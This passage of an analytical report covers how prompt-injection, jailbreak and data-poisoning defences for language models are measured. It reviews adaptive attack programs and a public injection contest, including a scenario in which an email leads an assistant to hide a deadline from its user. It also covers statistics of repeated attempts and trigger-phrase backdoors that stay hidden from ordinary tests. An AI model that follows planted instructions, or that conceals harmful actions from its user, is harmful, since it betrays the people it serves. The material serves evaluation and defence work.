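He, Wang and colleagues, the team behind PIPETTE, measured the gap again in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). They tested seven defences on two small open models. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates across the defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded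 up to 50% of the time against several of the defences that did best on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

Some of this gap may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive for that, so the team ran them on 40 cases in which the model had already proved vulnerable. Fixed attacks would probably have scored higher on those 40 too. The result points in the same direction as that of Nasr and colleagues, but the 20-point gap on Qwen3-4B does not isolate the effect of adaptation.

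In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested a narrower danger, the leaking of secrets, in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's standing instructions and built an attacker program to extract them through ordinary conversation. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten attacks per round, kept the best five and used what it had learned in the next round. The team tested nine configurations, from no defences to all of them at once.

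After 25 rounds, the undefended chatbot had revealed everything, but most of the defences had allowed partial leaks at worst. A buyer who saw only those results would have had little reason to expect what happened when the team let the attacker continue for up to 500 rounds. A screen for malicious input allowed a leak that met the researchers' threshold for critical in round 39, and security rules in the instructions did so in round 49. The most durable defence that relied on instructions to the model lasted until round 277.

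Only the two configurations with an output filter never leaked. The filter is ordinary code outside the model that blocks any response containing text from the standing instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

However, a result of zero leaks was nearly inevitable, because the researchers detected leaks in almost the same way as the filter did, by looking for exact pieces of the secret text. If a response contained a leak that their scoring could recognise, the filter would normally have stopped it first. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could get past both the filter and the scoring. They also have an interest in the result, since the lead authors' company, Swept AI, sells this kind of testing.

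Their more modest finding, that a text comparison kept exact copies of a known secret from getting out, is still useful. An attacker who persuades the model to ignore its instructions can't change the result of the comparison. The mail assistant is harder to protect, because it has many confidential documents and could reveal their contents in a paraphrase. A comparable protection would be a rule in the mail program that blocks all messages to addresses outside the company, whatever the model has read.

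*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides recent figures on jailbreaks of leading commercial models. Franco, who heads an AI security laboratory at an Italian research institute, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

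Fixed disguises, which alter a request by a set formula such as an encoding, nearly always failed. Opus 4.8 gave a harmful answer in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%) and Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 (0.04%). Franco did not test these disguises on Fable 5.1. He also used an adaptive tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. The search succeeded for 8.5% of the requests on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1.

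The two sets of figures have different denominators, which exaggerates the contrast. Franco tried six disguises on every request and counted each one as an attempt, whereas a whole tree search counts once. If all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the disguises worked on about 1.0% of requests. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.2% on Fable 5. The search succeeded on at least eight times the share of requests that the disguises did on Opus 4.8, and at least 23 times the share on Fable 5. Both differences are large, but the one on Opus 4.8 is much smaller than the fiftyfold gap between 0.17% and 8.5%.

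Not all of the difference comes from learning from the target's responses, either. In Franco's step-by-step count for Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first of three steps, when the attacker model had little or nothing from the target to learn from. Much of the search's advantage over the disguises may come from writing a new prompt for each request, and the rest from learning from refusals.

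Fable 5's good result is also partly due to its empty replies, which can't be harmful. It returned an answer to only 56.1% of the prompts in the main comparison, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered prompts, the tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. A user might be equally safe with either model, but would get less use out of Fable 5.

These rates are far below the 90% and more that Nasr and colleagues reached a year earlier. The Claude models are newer and stronger than most of the systems in that study, which probably explains some of the drop. But Franco's search was also shallow, and he measured only jailbreaks, so the figures don't show how much of the old gap has closed. Current products can still have such a gap. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August 2026 an outside researcher reported success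 rates of 60 to 80%, in sets of five runs, against the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent. A commissioned test of that mode had found a rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios.

### Many attacks, few techniques

Developers can respond by running an adaptive attacker against their own model and training the model on every attack that works. In November 2026, the PIPETTE study tested whether collecting more of these attacks makes the model safer.

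He and colleagues ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training, two of them adaptive. They recorded the worst of the three results for each copy. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 47.5% of the test cases, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 27.5%.

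The test had only 40 cases, so those percentages represent 19 and 11 cases. Zorz (2026) also reports, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, that the researchers chose cases in which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. The rates therefore describe known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. They also built their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet in its collection. The table gives the worst result for each trained model as a number of cases out of 40.

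| Model and training | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks | After PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave a worse defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three are weak evidence. Those two were on Llama, where the collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671) and the results differed by one or two cases. On Qwen3-4B, where the sizes did differ, the smaller collection did better by eight cases under one training method, and the larger did better by one case under the other. Even a difference of eight cases would arise by chance more than one time in twenty if the two copies of the model were equally vulnerable and the results independent.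 The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably produce a safer model, but much weaker evidence that it makes the model less safe.

PIPETTE-Red's column shows that size itself is not the problem. Its collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, and they produced the best defence every time. The researchers think that variety made the difference. An attack program that has found one working trick can collect reward by repeating it on task after task. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which a program can produce without changing the technique. A model trained on thousands of rewordings may therefore have learned to resist only a few techniques.

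To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. They then scored how well the list accounted for a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell after an early stage, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because PIPETTE-Red had trained with a reward based on the same kind of score, and the collections differed in size and in how the programs had sampled them. He and colleagues call a lack of variety only the "likely" cause.

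Imitation training gave good results against attacks, but the model also completed fewer ordinary tasks. When not under attack, the Llama model completed 40% of these tasks before any training, but only 15 to 16% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. An agent that completes fewer tasks overall will also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions, so a falling attack success rate can partly reflect a loss of ability. When trained with PIPETTE's own method instead of the standard ones, the same model completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

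*AutoPI* (November 2026) applies the distinction between attacks and techniques by measuring coverage, the share of techniques in a catalogue that produce at least one successful injection. For example, in a test with 20 techniques and 100 scenarios, an attacker who broke 90 scenarios with the same technique would have a success rate of 90% but a coverage of 5%. An attacker who broke only 30 scenarios but used 12 techniques to do so would have a success rate of 30% and a coverage of 60%. Developers looking for vulnerabilities would learn more from the second attacker. However, AutoPI's program stops at its first success in each scenario, so which techniques count towards coverage depends partly on the order in which the program tries them.

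Fixed prompt sets are often narrow in the same way. *SoK* (2026) catalogues injection techniques and sorts attack templates from existing collections into broad classes. It found that 77% of the templates draw on only one or two classes. This count excludes one large contest dataset because near-duplicates would have dominated the results. If the 500 prompts for the invented mail assistant are rewordings of five techniques, the test is closer to five trials than to 500. The dashboard could show this by listing the techniques next to the number of prompts.

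### How strong is the attacker?

One objection to adaptive tests is that most real attackers are much weaker than the ones in these studies. Few have research staff, and few can watch an agent's every step as they revise an attack. The stranger who writes to the mail assistant may learn only whether a document arrives. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters remain useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Cost can also discourage attackers. In *SecPO* (October 2026), a trained defence cut the success rate of adaptive attacks about tenfold and raised the average cost of a successful one from $5.92 to $34.90.

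Whether $35 deters an attacker depends on what they stand to gain. It would probably deter a casual attacker who wants to read an ordinary inbox, but not a competitor who wants a company's customer list. Attackers can also reuse an attack once they have developed it. CAISI's attacks worked in environments they weren't designed for, and anyone who can buy the same assistant can practice on a private copy, with all the feedback they wouldn't get from the victim's copy. The objection is therefore weaker for popular products than for unusual systems that outsiders can't obtain.

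Others reply that some defences hold up under adaptive attack. PromptArmor, a research defence from 2025 that shares its name with the security firm, reportedly withstood one adaptive method. In their June paper, He and colleagues tested a defence that checks whether each action serves the user's task, and all six of their adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. In the PIPETTE study, two adaptive searches succeeded in 0 to 10% of the 40 cases on three fully trained models. In both papers, the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. The attacker in PIPETTE was a small language model with four billion parameters, and it had no instructions for getting round this particular defence.

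The strength of the attacker can greatly change the result. Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, while PIPETTE's best search succeeded only 12.5% of the time against a MetaSecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B. The same search succeeded only 17.5% of the time against the plain Llama model, which had no defence. Either the search was weak or the model was not capable enough to carry out an attacker's task, and in both cases the 12.5% is little evidence of how well MetaSecAlign works.

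This suggests a simple check, which is to try the attack on an undefended system first. Let *r* be the probability, before the test, that a system is robust, and let *d* be the chance that the attack program breaks a system that isn't. If the program fails, the probability that the system is robust becomes

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)).

Starting from *r* = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.91 if a program that breaks 90% of weak systems fails. It rises only to 0.56 if the program breaks 20% of them. By this standard, PIPETTE's most convincing result is for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, even though attacks still succeed most often on that model after the training. The stronger search broke 92.5% of cases before it and 10% after. On Llama, the search broke 17.5% before and 2.5% after, which is a lower final rate but weaker evidence for the defence.

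Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues reported an extreme case in *RAISED* (October 2026). Their training method had cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, the program that broke more than two thirds of the practice tasks in the PIPETTE study. In most of their setups PISmith never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and couldn't improve its attacks. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left these runs out of their results and limited their claims to fixed attacks. By the formula above, "not evidence" is slightly too strong, but *d* may be close to zero if the program never has a first success.

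Adaptive tests are also worse than fixed sets at detecting that a new version has become less secure. An adaptive attacker behaves differently in every run, and developers replace it as better ones appear. Franco tested one-shot persuasion, an attack that reframes a request once without using the model's response. It succeeded on 0.42% of requests with Fable 5 and on 7.63% with its successor, Fable 5.1. But he had changed the attacker model between the two rounds, because the old one was no longer the strongest available, so some of the increase may come from more persuasive writing. He considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain. He could have compared the two versions without that doubt if he had also replayed the exact prompts from the first round.

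## How do repeated attempts and attacker effort change the result?

A stranger who can send the mail assistant one malicious email can usually send a hundred, so the company's board would want to know how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This is the same formula that explained how extra samples can inflate a jailbreak method's score. We can test the formula against results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

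Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks from a public contest, each of which had worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rate is slightly lower than this for ten attempts and far lower for a hundred.

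The formula also gives rates that are too high for rival models. In the launch chart that Willison described, the rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts were 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8% for GPT-5.1. For both models, the formula predicts about 74% after ten attempts and practically 100% after a hundred.

### Easy targets and hard ones

The shortfall is probably mainly because some targets are much harder than others. An attacker breaks the easy ones early, so further attempts on them add nothing to the share of targets broken, while attempts on the hard ones keep failing. If target *i* falls with probability *p*ᵢ per attempt, the share broken after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*. That average can't exceed the formula's value at the average *p*, because the curve flattens as *p* rises.

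Two simple, invented mixtures of targets reproduce the results for Opus 4.5 well. In mixture A, 63% of targets have a 7.5% chance of being breached on each attempt, and the rest are never breached. In mixture B, the chance per attempt is 8% for 58% of targets and 0.12% for the other 42%.

| Attempts | Reported | Same chance for every target | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
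| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 100% | 63% | 87% |

No target in either mixture has the average 4.7% chance of being broken, so a company would want to know which kind of target its own assistant is. The success rates for the two mixtures match up to a hundred attempts and then diverge. Under A, an attacker gains nothing from another 900 attempts, while under B those attempts break more than half of the remaining targets. We can't tell from the published rates which mixture is correct, so the rate at a hundred attempts is a poor guide to what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

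Attackers who learn from their failures should succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises as they learn. But differences between targets can lower the success rate by more than learning raises it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a coding agent against Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program. With extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with the 45% the formula predicts.

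The results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface are more extreme. VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the reported rate for 200 attempts was 78.6%. That rate matches 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios, so apparently all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios. The rate with safeguards, 57.1%, would be 8 out of 14.

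### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) documents repeated attempts in detail, using results from a three-week public contest. Gray Swan ran the contest with $40,000 in prizes and sponsorship from AI laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

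The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved software tools, 15 coding and 8 a graphical interface. In each, an agent was partway through an ordinary task and the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or part of a webpage. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The attacker wants the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

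To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and keep the user from noticing. Code checked whether the agent took the action. A language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and every score had to exceed 7. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, including the strongest, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. For some models, successes rose faster for a while. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when participants found an effective strategy and began to reuse it.

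This steady growth doesn't contradict the flattening curve for Opus 4.5 on the other benchmark, because the contest total includes repeat successes against the same scenario, while the other curve counts each target only once. In the contest, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios (excluding four from a trial round), or about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which could explain part of the gap, but the result again suggests a mix of easy and hard targets.

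Attacks therefore succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 35% of scenarios. The scenario rate matters more to a company with a single assistant and many attackers. A company estimating how many of tomorrow's hostile emails will succeed would start from the attempt rate, though neither rate exactly measures what these companies want to know.

### Why the same model scored 0.5% and 4.7%

Opus 4.5's attack success rate is nine times as high on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark as in the Arena. Both rates can be correct, mostly because the two tests select attacks differently. The Arena rate covers every attempt, including first drafts and failed ideas, while the benchmark consists of attacks that had already worked on other models.

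The Arena's organisers measured the effect of this selection by rerunning 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks against all the models. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of them, five times its rate in the contest, although the scenarios and the model were the same. Part of that increase comes from 44 attacks in the set that had already succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the contest.

The source of the selected attacks also affects the result. Those 44 attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the contest. Attacks rarely transferred in the opposite direction, and those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mainly of attacks on weak models will make a strong model look nearly invulnerable.

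The remaining difference has several possible causes. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, as Anthropic describes it, also covers direct injection and jailbreaks, and success rates rose for all models when these were added to the indirect attacks. The Arena counted an attack as successful only if the model's reply also concealed the harmful action from the user. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed this check only 23.7% of the time, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts. If the mail assistant sent a customer list to a stranger and then told the user, the Arena would record a failed attack even though the stranger had received the list.

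Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are an "upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability" and don't show how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the mail assistant would usually know neither. This is a good reason to expect lower rates outside the contest, but they could also be higher. More skilled attackers might have succeeded more often with the same information, attackers who don't care about concealment have an easier task, and the rules excluded attacks that unfold over several exchanges.

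### The laboratories' figures in 2026

By mid-2026 the Agent Red Teaming benchmark was too easy to show differences between successive Claude models, so Anthropic replaced it with one built on the Arena. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers on the new benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen against Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate within fifteen attempts, at 16.5%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

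These results don't establish a twentyfold improvement over the 4.7% for Opus 4.5 eight months earlier, because the scenarios and attacks had changed and the maximum number of attempts had dropped from 100 to 15. Running old and new models through the same test gives better evidence of progress, and the July browser test showed a large improvement against the attacks it used. Without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. The number of scenarios broken fell from 81 to 11 out of 129.

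The September figures for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen, come from a larger set of attacks on which Opus 5 scored 0.4% and 4.8%. Anthropic counted only five successes in 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1. If the runs were independent, the true single-attempt rate could be between about 0.02% and 0.16%, and the uncertainty is greater if several of the five successes came from one scenario. Even the top of that range is well below Opus 5's 0.4%, so the improvement on this set is probably real. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, reached 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

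Models that contest participants attacked tend to do worse on a benchmark built from the contest, so Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not targets. It tests its own models without their special safeguards against prompt injection, but rivals' public services may include such safeguards.

Anthropic ran its own adaptive tests of the same model with a stronger attacker. The table shows the September results with extended reasoning on. Each cell gives the share of successful attempts, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser test and 200 in the others.

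| Test | Opus 5, no injection safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 0.18%; 1 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
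| Browser | 2.09%; 7 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Both coding attackers are versions of Shade. Gray Swan trained the second one for longer and on a wider range of attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios rose from under 3% of attempts to over 90%. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test. But Gray Swan trained the earlier version on them too, so that can't explain the difference in success rates.

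Whether a safeguard looks effective can also depend on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic's injection detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. An attacker who succeeds 18% of the time needs five or six attempts on average, compared with about one for an attacker who succeeds nine times in ten. The extra four or five attempts hardly matter when 200 are available, but they would matter a great deal if the company noticed the failures or limited the number of attempts.

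It is also unclear how well the Fable 5.1 rates reflect the model itself, because the older Opus 4.8 answers instead when a filter judges that a request involves dangerous cyber work. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid answer. Against the stronger attacker, every success came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Fable 5.1 may be that robust, but the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so those 2,826 were probably not a fair sample. The combined rate is still the relevant one for a customer, since the product includes both models.

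Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 since September, and its system card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rates above are for earlier models and shouldn't be assumed to apply to Fable 5.2.

### What zero successes show

In the July browser test no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with auto mode on, the result behind the headline that the model "may have solved" the problem. (Auto mode combines the injection detectors with a filter that blocks dangerous actions.) Suppose that in truth a share *q* of all such scenarios would fall. The chance of seeing none fall in a random sample of 129 is (1 − *q*)^129. This drops below 5% only when *q* exceeds

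1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

With 95% confidence, the true share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed is at most about 2.3%. For *n* scenarios without a success, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. The September test also had no successes against Opus 5, in 110 scenarios, so its limit is 2.7%. To support a claim that attacks would succeed in fewer than one scenario in a thousand, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success.

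The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario in the July test, for a total of 1,290. Anthropic's results without safeguards show that attempts on the same scenario are not independent, so dividing 3 by 1,290 does not give a valid limit of 0.23%. In those results, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48, all within 11 scenarios. If the successes had been spread randomly among the attempts, they would have occurred in about 40 scenarios. Within the 11 scenarios, more than two in five attempts succeeded. Ten attempts at a scenario therefore mostly show how that scenario behaves, and an eleventh would add much less information than an attempt at a new scenario.

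Even the 2.3% limit is valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, and they aren't, because Anthropic chose them. In the September version, its testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and then tried them on the newer ones, so the zeros come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent. By the same calculation, the commissioned test with no successes in 72 scenarios allowed a true rate of up to 4.1%, but the outside researcher used different attacks and broke auto mode in most of his runs.

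A zero success rate also may not hold for the next model or the next version of a test. When Opus 4.5 operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, Shade failed in every scenario, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. Anthropic said that the model had "fully saturated" the benchmark and that it would develop stronger attacks. Its published 200-attempt rates for other configurations are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the zero was presumably 0 out of 14, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The corresponding rate for the next version, Opus 4.6, was 78.6%, as mentioned above. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the attacks became stronger, the model became weaker, or both.

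### Hours, bounties and prizes

Since determined attackers eventually break nearly every model, some evaluators measure how much work it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute measures the hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. This measure remains useful after success rates reach 100%. If testers break two models every time, the first in ten minutes and the second in ten hours, the success rate is the same for both, but the second model will stop many more attackers.

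The Arena's rates give a rough measure of the effort needed for a successful attack. Participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts are a poor unit of effort, though, because one participant may change a word while another may spend an evening on a new idea. Hours worked are a better measure, especially when the participants' skills and access to the system are known.

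Estimates of the hours needed to find a jailbreak are imprecise because they usually come from very few searches. Suppose, for simplicity, that a team has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work. If it finds one after 10 hours, the 95% confidence interval for its average time runs from under 3 hours to almost 400. A search that finds nothing is easier to interpret. If a team works for *T* hours without success, its chance of success per hour is at most about 3/*T*, by the same reasoning as for the browser scenarios. Thirty hours without success would therefore put that team's average time at about 10 hours or more, though a team with different techniques might need only one hour.

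In a live bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who break its current product. Unlike a benchmark of older attacks, a bounty lets participants tailor their attacks to the newest model and its defences. Anthropic included results from live bounties in earlier system cards, but was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. An unclaimed bounty is evidence of security only if capable people tried hard to claim it. Companies should therefore publish the number of successes along with how many people took part, how long they worked and how much they could have earned.

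Prize money is an even less reliable guide to an attacker's costs. The Arena's pool comes to less than $5 per successful attack and about $86 per participant. These averages don't show what a successful injection costs, because many participants presumably worked for practice, reputation or fun, and most of the pool may have gone to a few of them. A larger prize could also attract specialists who ignored this one, and the same models would then look weaker.

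In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also found five families of attacks that worked in several scenarios with only minor changes. Each of the four most widely effective families came from a single participant. The most successful family consisted of 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Without that participant, the contest might have made those models look safer. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because most models faced 130 to 160 participants each, and attack success rates weren't clearly higher for models with more attackers.

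Hours and prizes also reflect only how hard it is to find an attack for the first time. Experts may need a month to find a universal jailbreak, but if someone posts it on a forum, an amateur can use it the next day without repeating that work.

Effort protects the mail assistant best when failed attempts have consequences. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, which its tests with 200 attempts leave out. Let *p* be the chance that an email succeeds, and *q* the chance that the company notices a failed one and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker then succeeds before being caught with probability

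*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With *p* = 0.5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the company notices a failed attempt is 33% if the company notices one failure in a hundred, and 5% if it notices one in ten. With *p* = 18%, the rate that the stronger version of Shade achieved against Opus 5 with safeguards on, the chance is 69% even if the company notices one failure in ten. The formula doesn't apply to an attacker who practises on a private copy of the assistant, because the company then has no earlier failures to notice.

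## Do prompt tests reveal data poisoning?

In the tests described so far, testers sent a malicious prompt or email and watched what the system did. With data poisoning, the attacker has usually finished before the test begins. The poisoned model or document store behaves normally on nearly every input, and testers don't know which inputs are the exceptions.

### Three places to plant poison

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web (pre-training). They then train it on smaller, chosen sets of examples to shape its behaviour or prepare it for a task (fine-tuning). Poisoned data in either set changes the model itself, so every AI system built on that model may be affected. Text planted in a document store or an assistant's memory doesn't change the model, and takes effect when the system passes that text to the model.

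In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) separates these cases because they can lead to the same harmful action but need different evidence and repairs. He adds that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside another system, because the trigger could be a date, the name of a connected tool or the content of a retrieved document.

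Poisoning a document store overlaps with indirect prompt injection. Suppose a stranger gets a document into the store that the invented mail assistant searches. If the assistant follows an instruction in the document, the attack is both poisoning and injection. If the document only gives a false delivery date, which the assistant repeats to a customer, the attack is poisoning but not injection.

| Place of the poison | What a prompt test could notice | What it would usually miss |
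|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | False claims or bad behaviour that appear on ordinary prompts | A backdoor, unless a prompt contains the trigger |
| Fine-tuning data | A general change in behaviour, such as fewer refusals | A backdoor, unless a prompt contains the trigger |
| Document store or memory | Wrong answers or actions, if testers query the live system on the poisoned subject | All of it, if they test the model without its store or memory |

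### One jailbreak rate for two different models

A backdoored model can refuse harmful requests as reliably as a clean one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The resulting models refused when the phrase was absent and mostly refused when a similar but wrong phrase replaced it. On standard ability tests, they scored about as well as models trained without poison.

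Suppose attacks succeed at a rate *a* on prompts without the trigger and *b* on prompts with it, and a share *q* of the test prompts contain the trigger. The expected jailbreak rate is then

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*,

which exceeds the clean model's rate by only *q*(*b* − *a*). If *a* is 1%, *b* is 100% and *q* is one in a million, the backdoor raises the rate from 1% to 1.0001%. No jailbreak test of ordinary size could detect that difference.

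Testers are unlikely to hit a rare trigger by chance. If each prompt independently has probability *q* of containing the trigger, the formula for repeated attempts gives a chance of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N* that at least one of *N* prompts contains it. When *q* is one in a million, this chance is 0.05% for the dashboard's 500 prompts and about 1% for 10,000. A 95% chance would take about three million prompts.

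The result depends heavily on *q*, which can be much higher than one in a million if the attacker builds the trigger from everyday words. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers of this kind activated the backdoor by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, depending on the model, and three-word triggers on 0.1% to 0.2%. At 0.2%, a set of 500 ordinary queries would have a 63% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. Even then, testers who read only the chat replies may notice nothing unusual if the backdoor makes an agent send data out through a tool.

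Backdoors often respond to more than the exact phrase, which raises *q* further. Microsoft (2026) found that partial or corrupted triggers often worked on backdoored open models, and that a single fragment was enough in some models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports harmful responses to words other than the planted ones. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned responded more narrowly to the exact trigger, perhaps because their training also included refusals of harmful requests without it.

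For some triggers, though, *q* is zero because no list of single prompts, however long, can contain them. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several small pieces of text scattered across a conversation, and others that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model.

### The 250-document experiment

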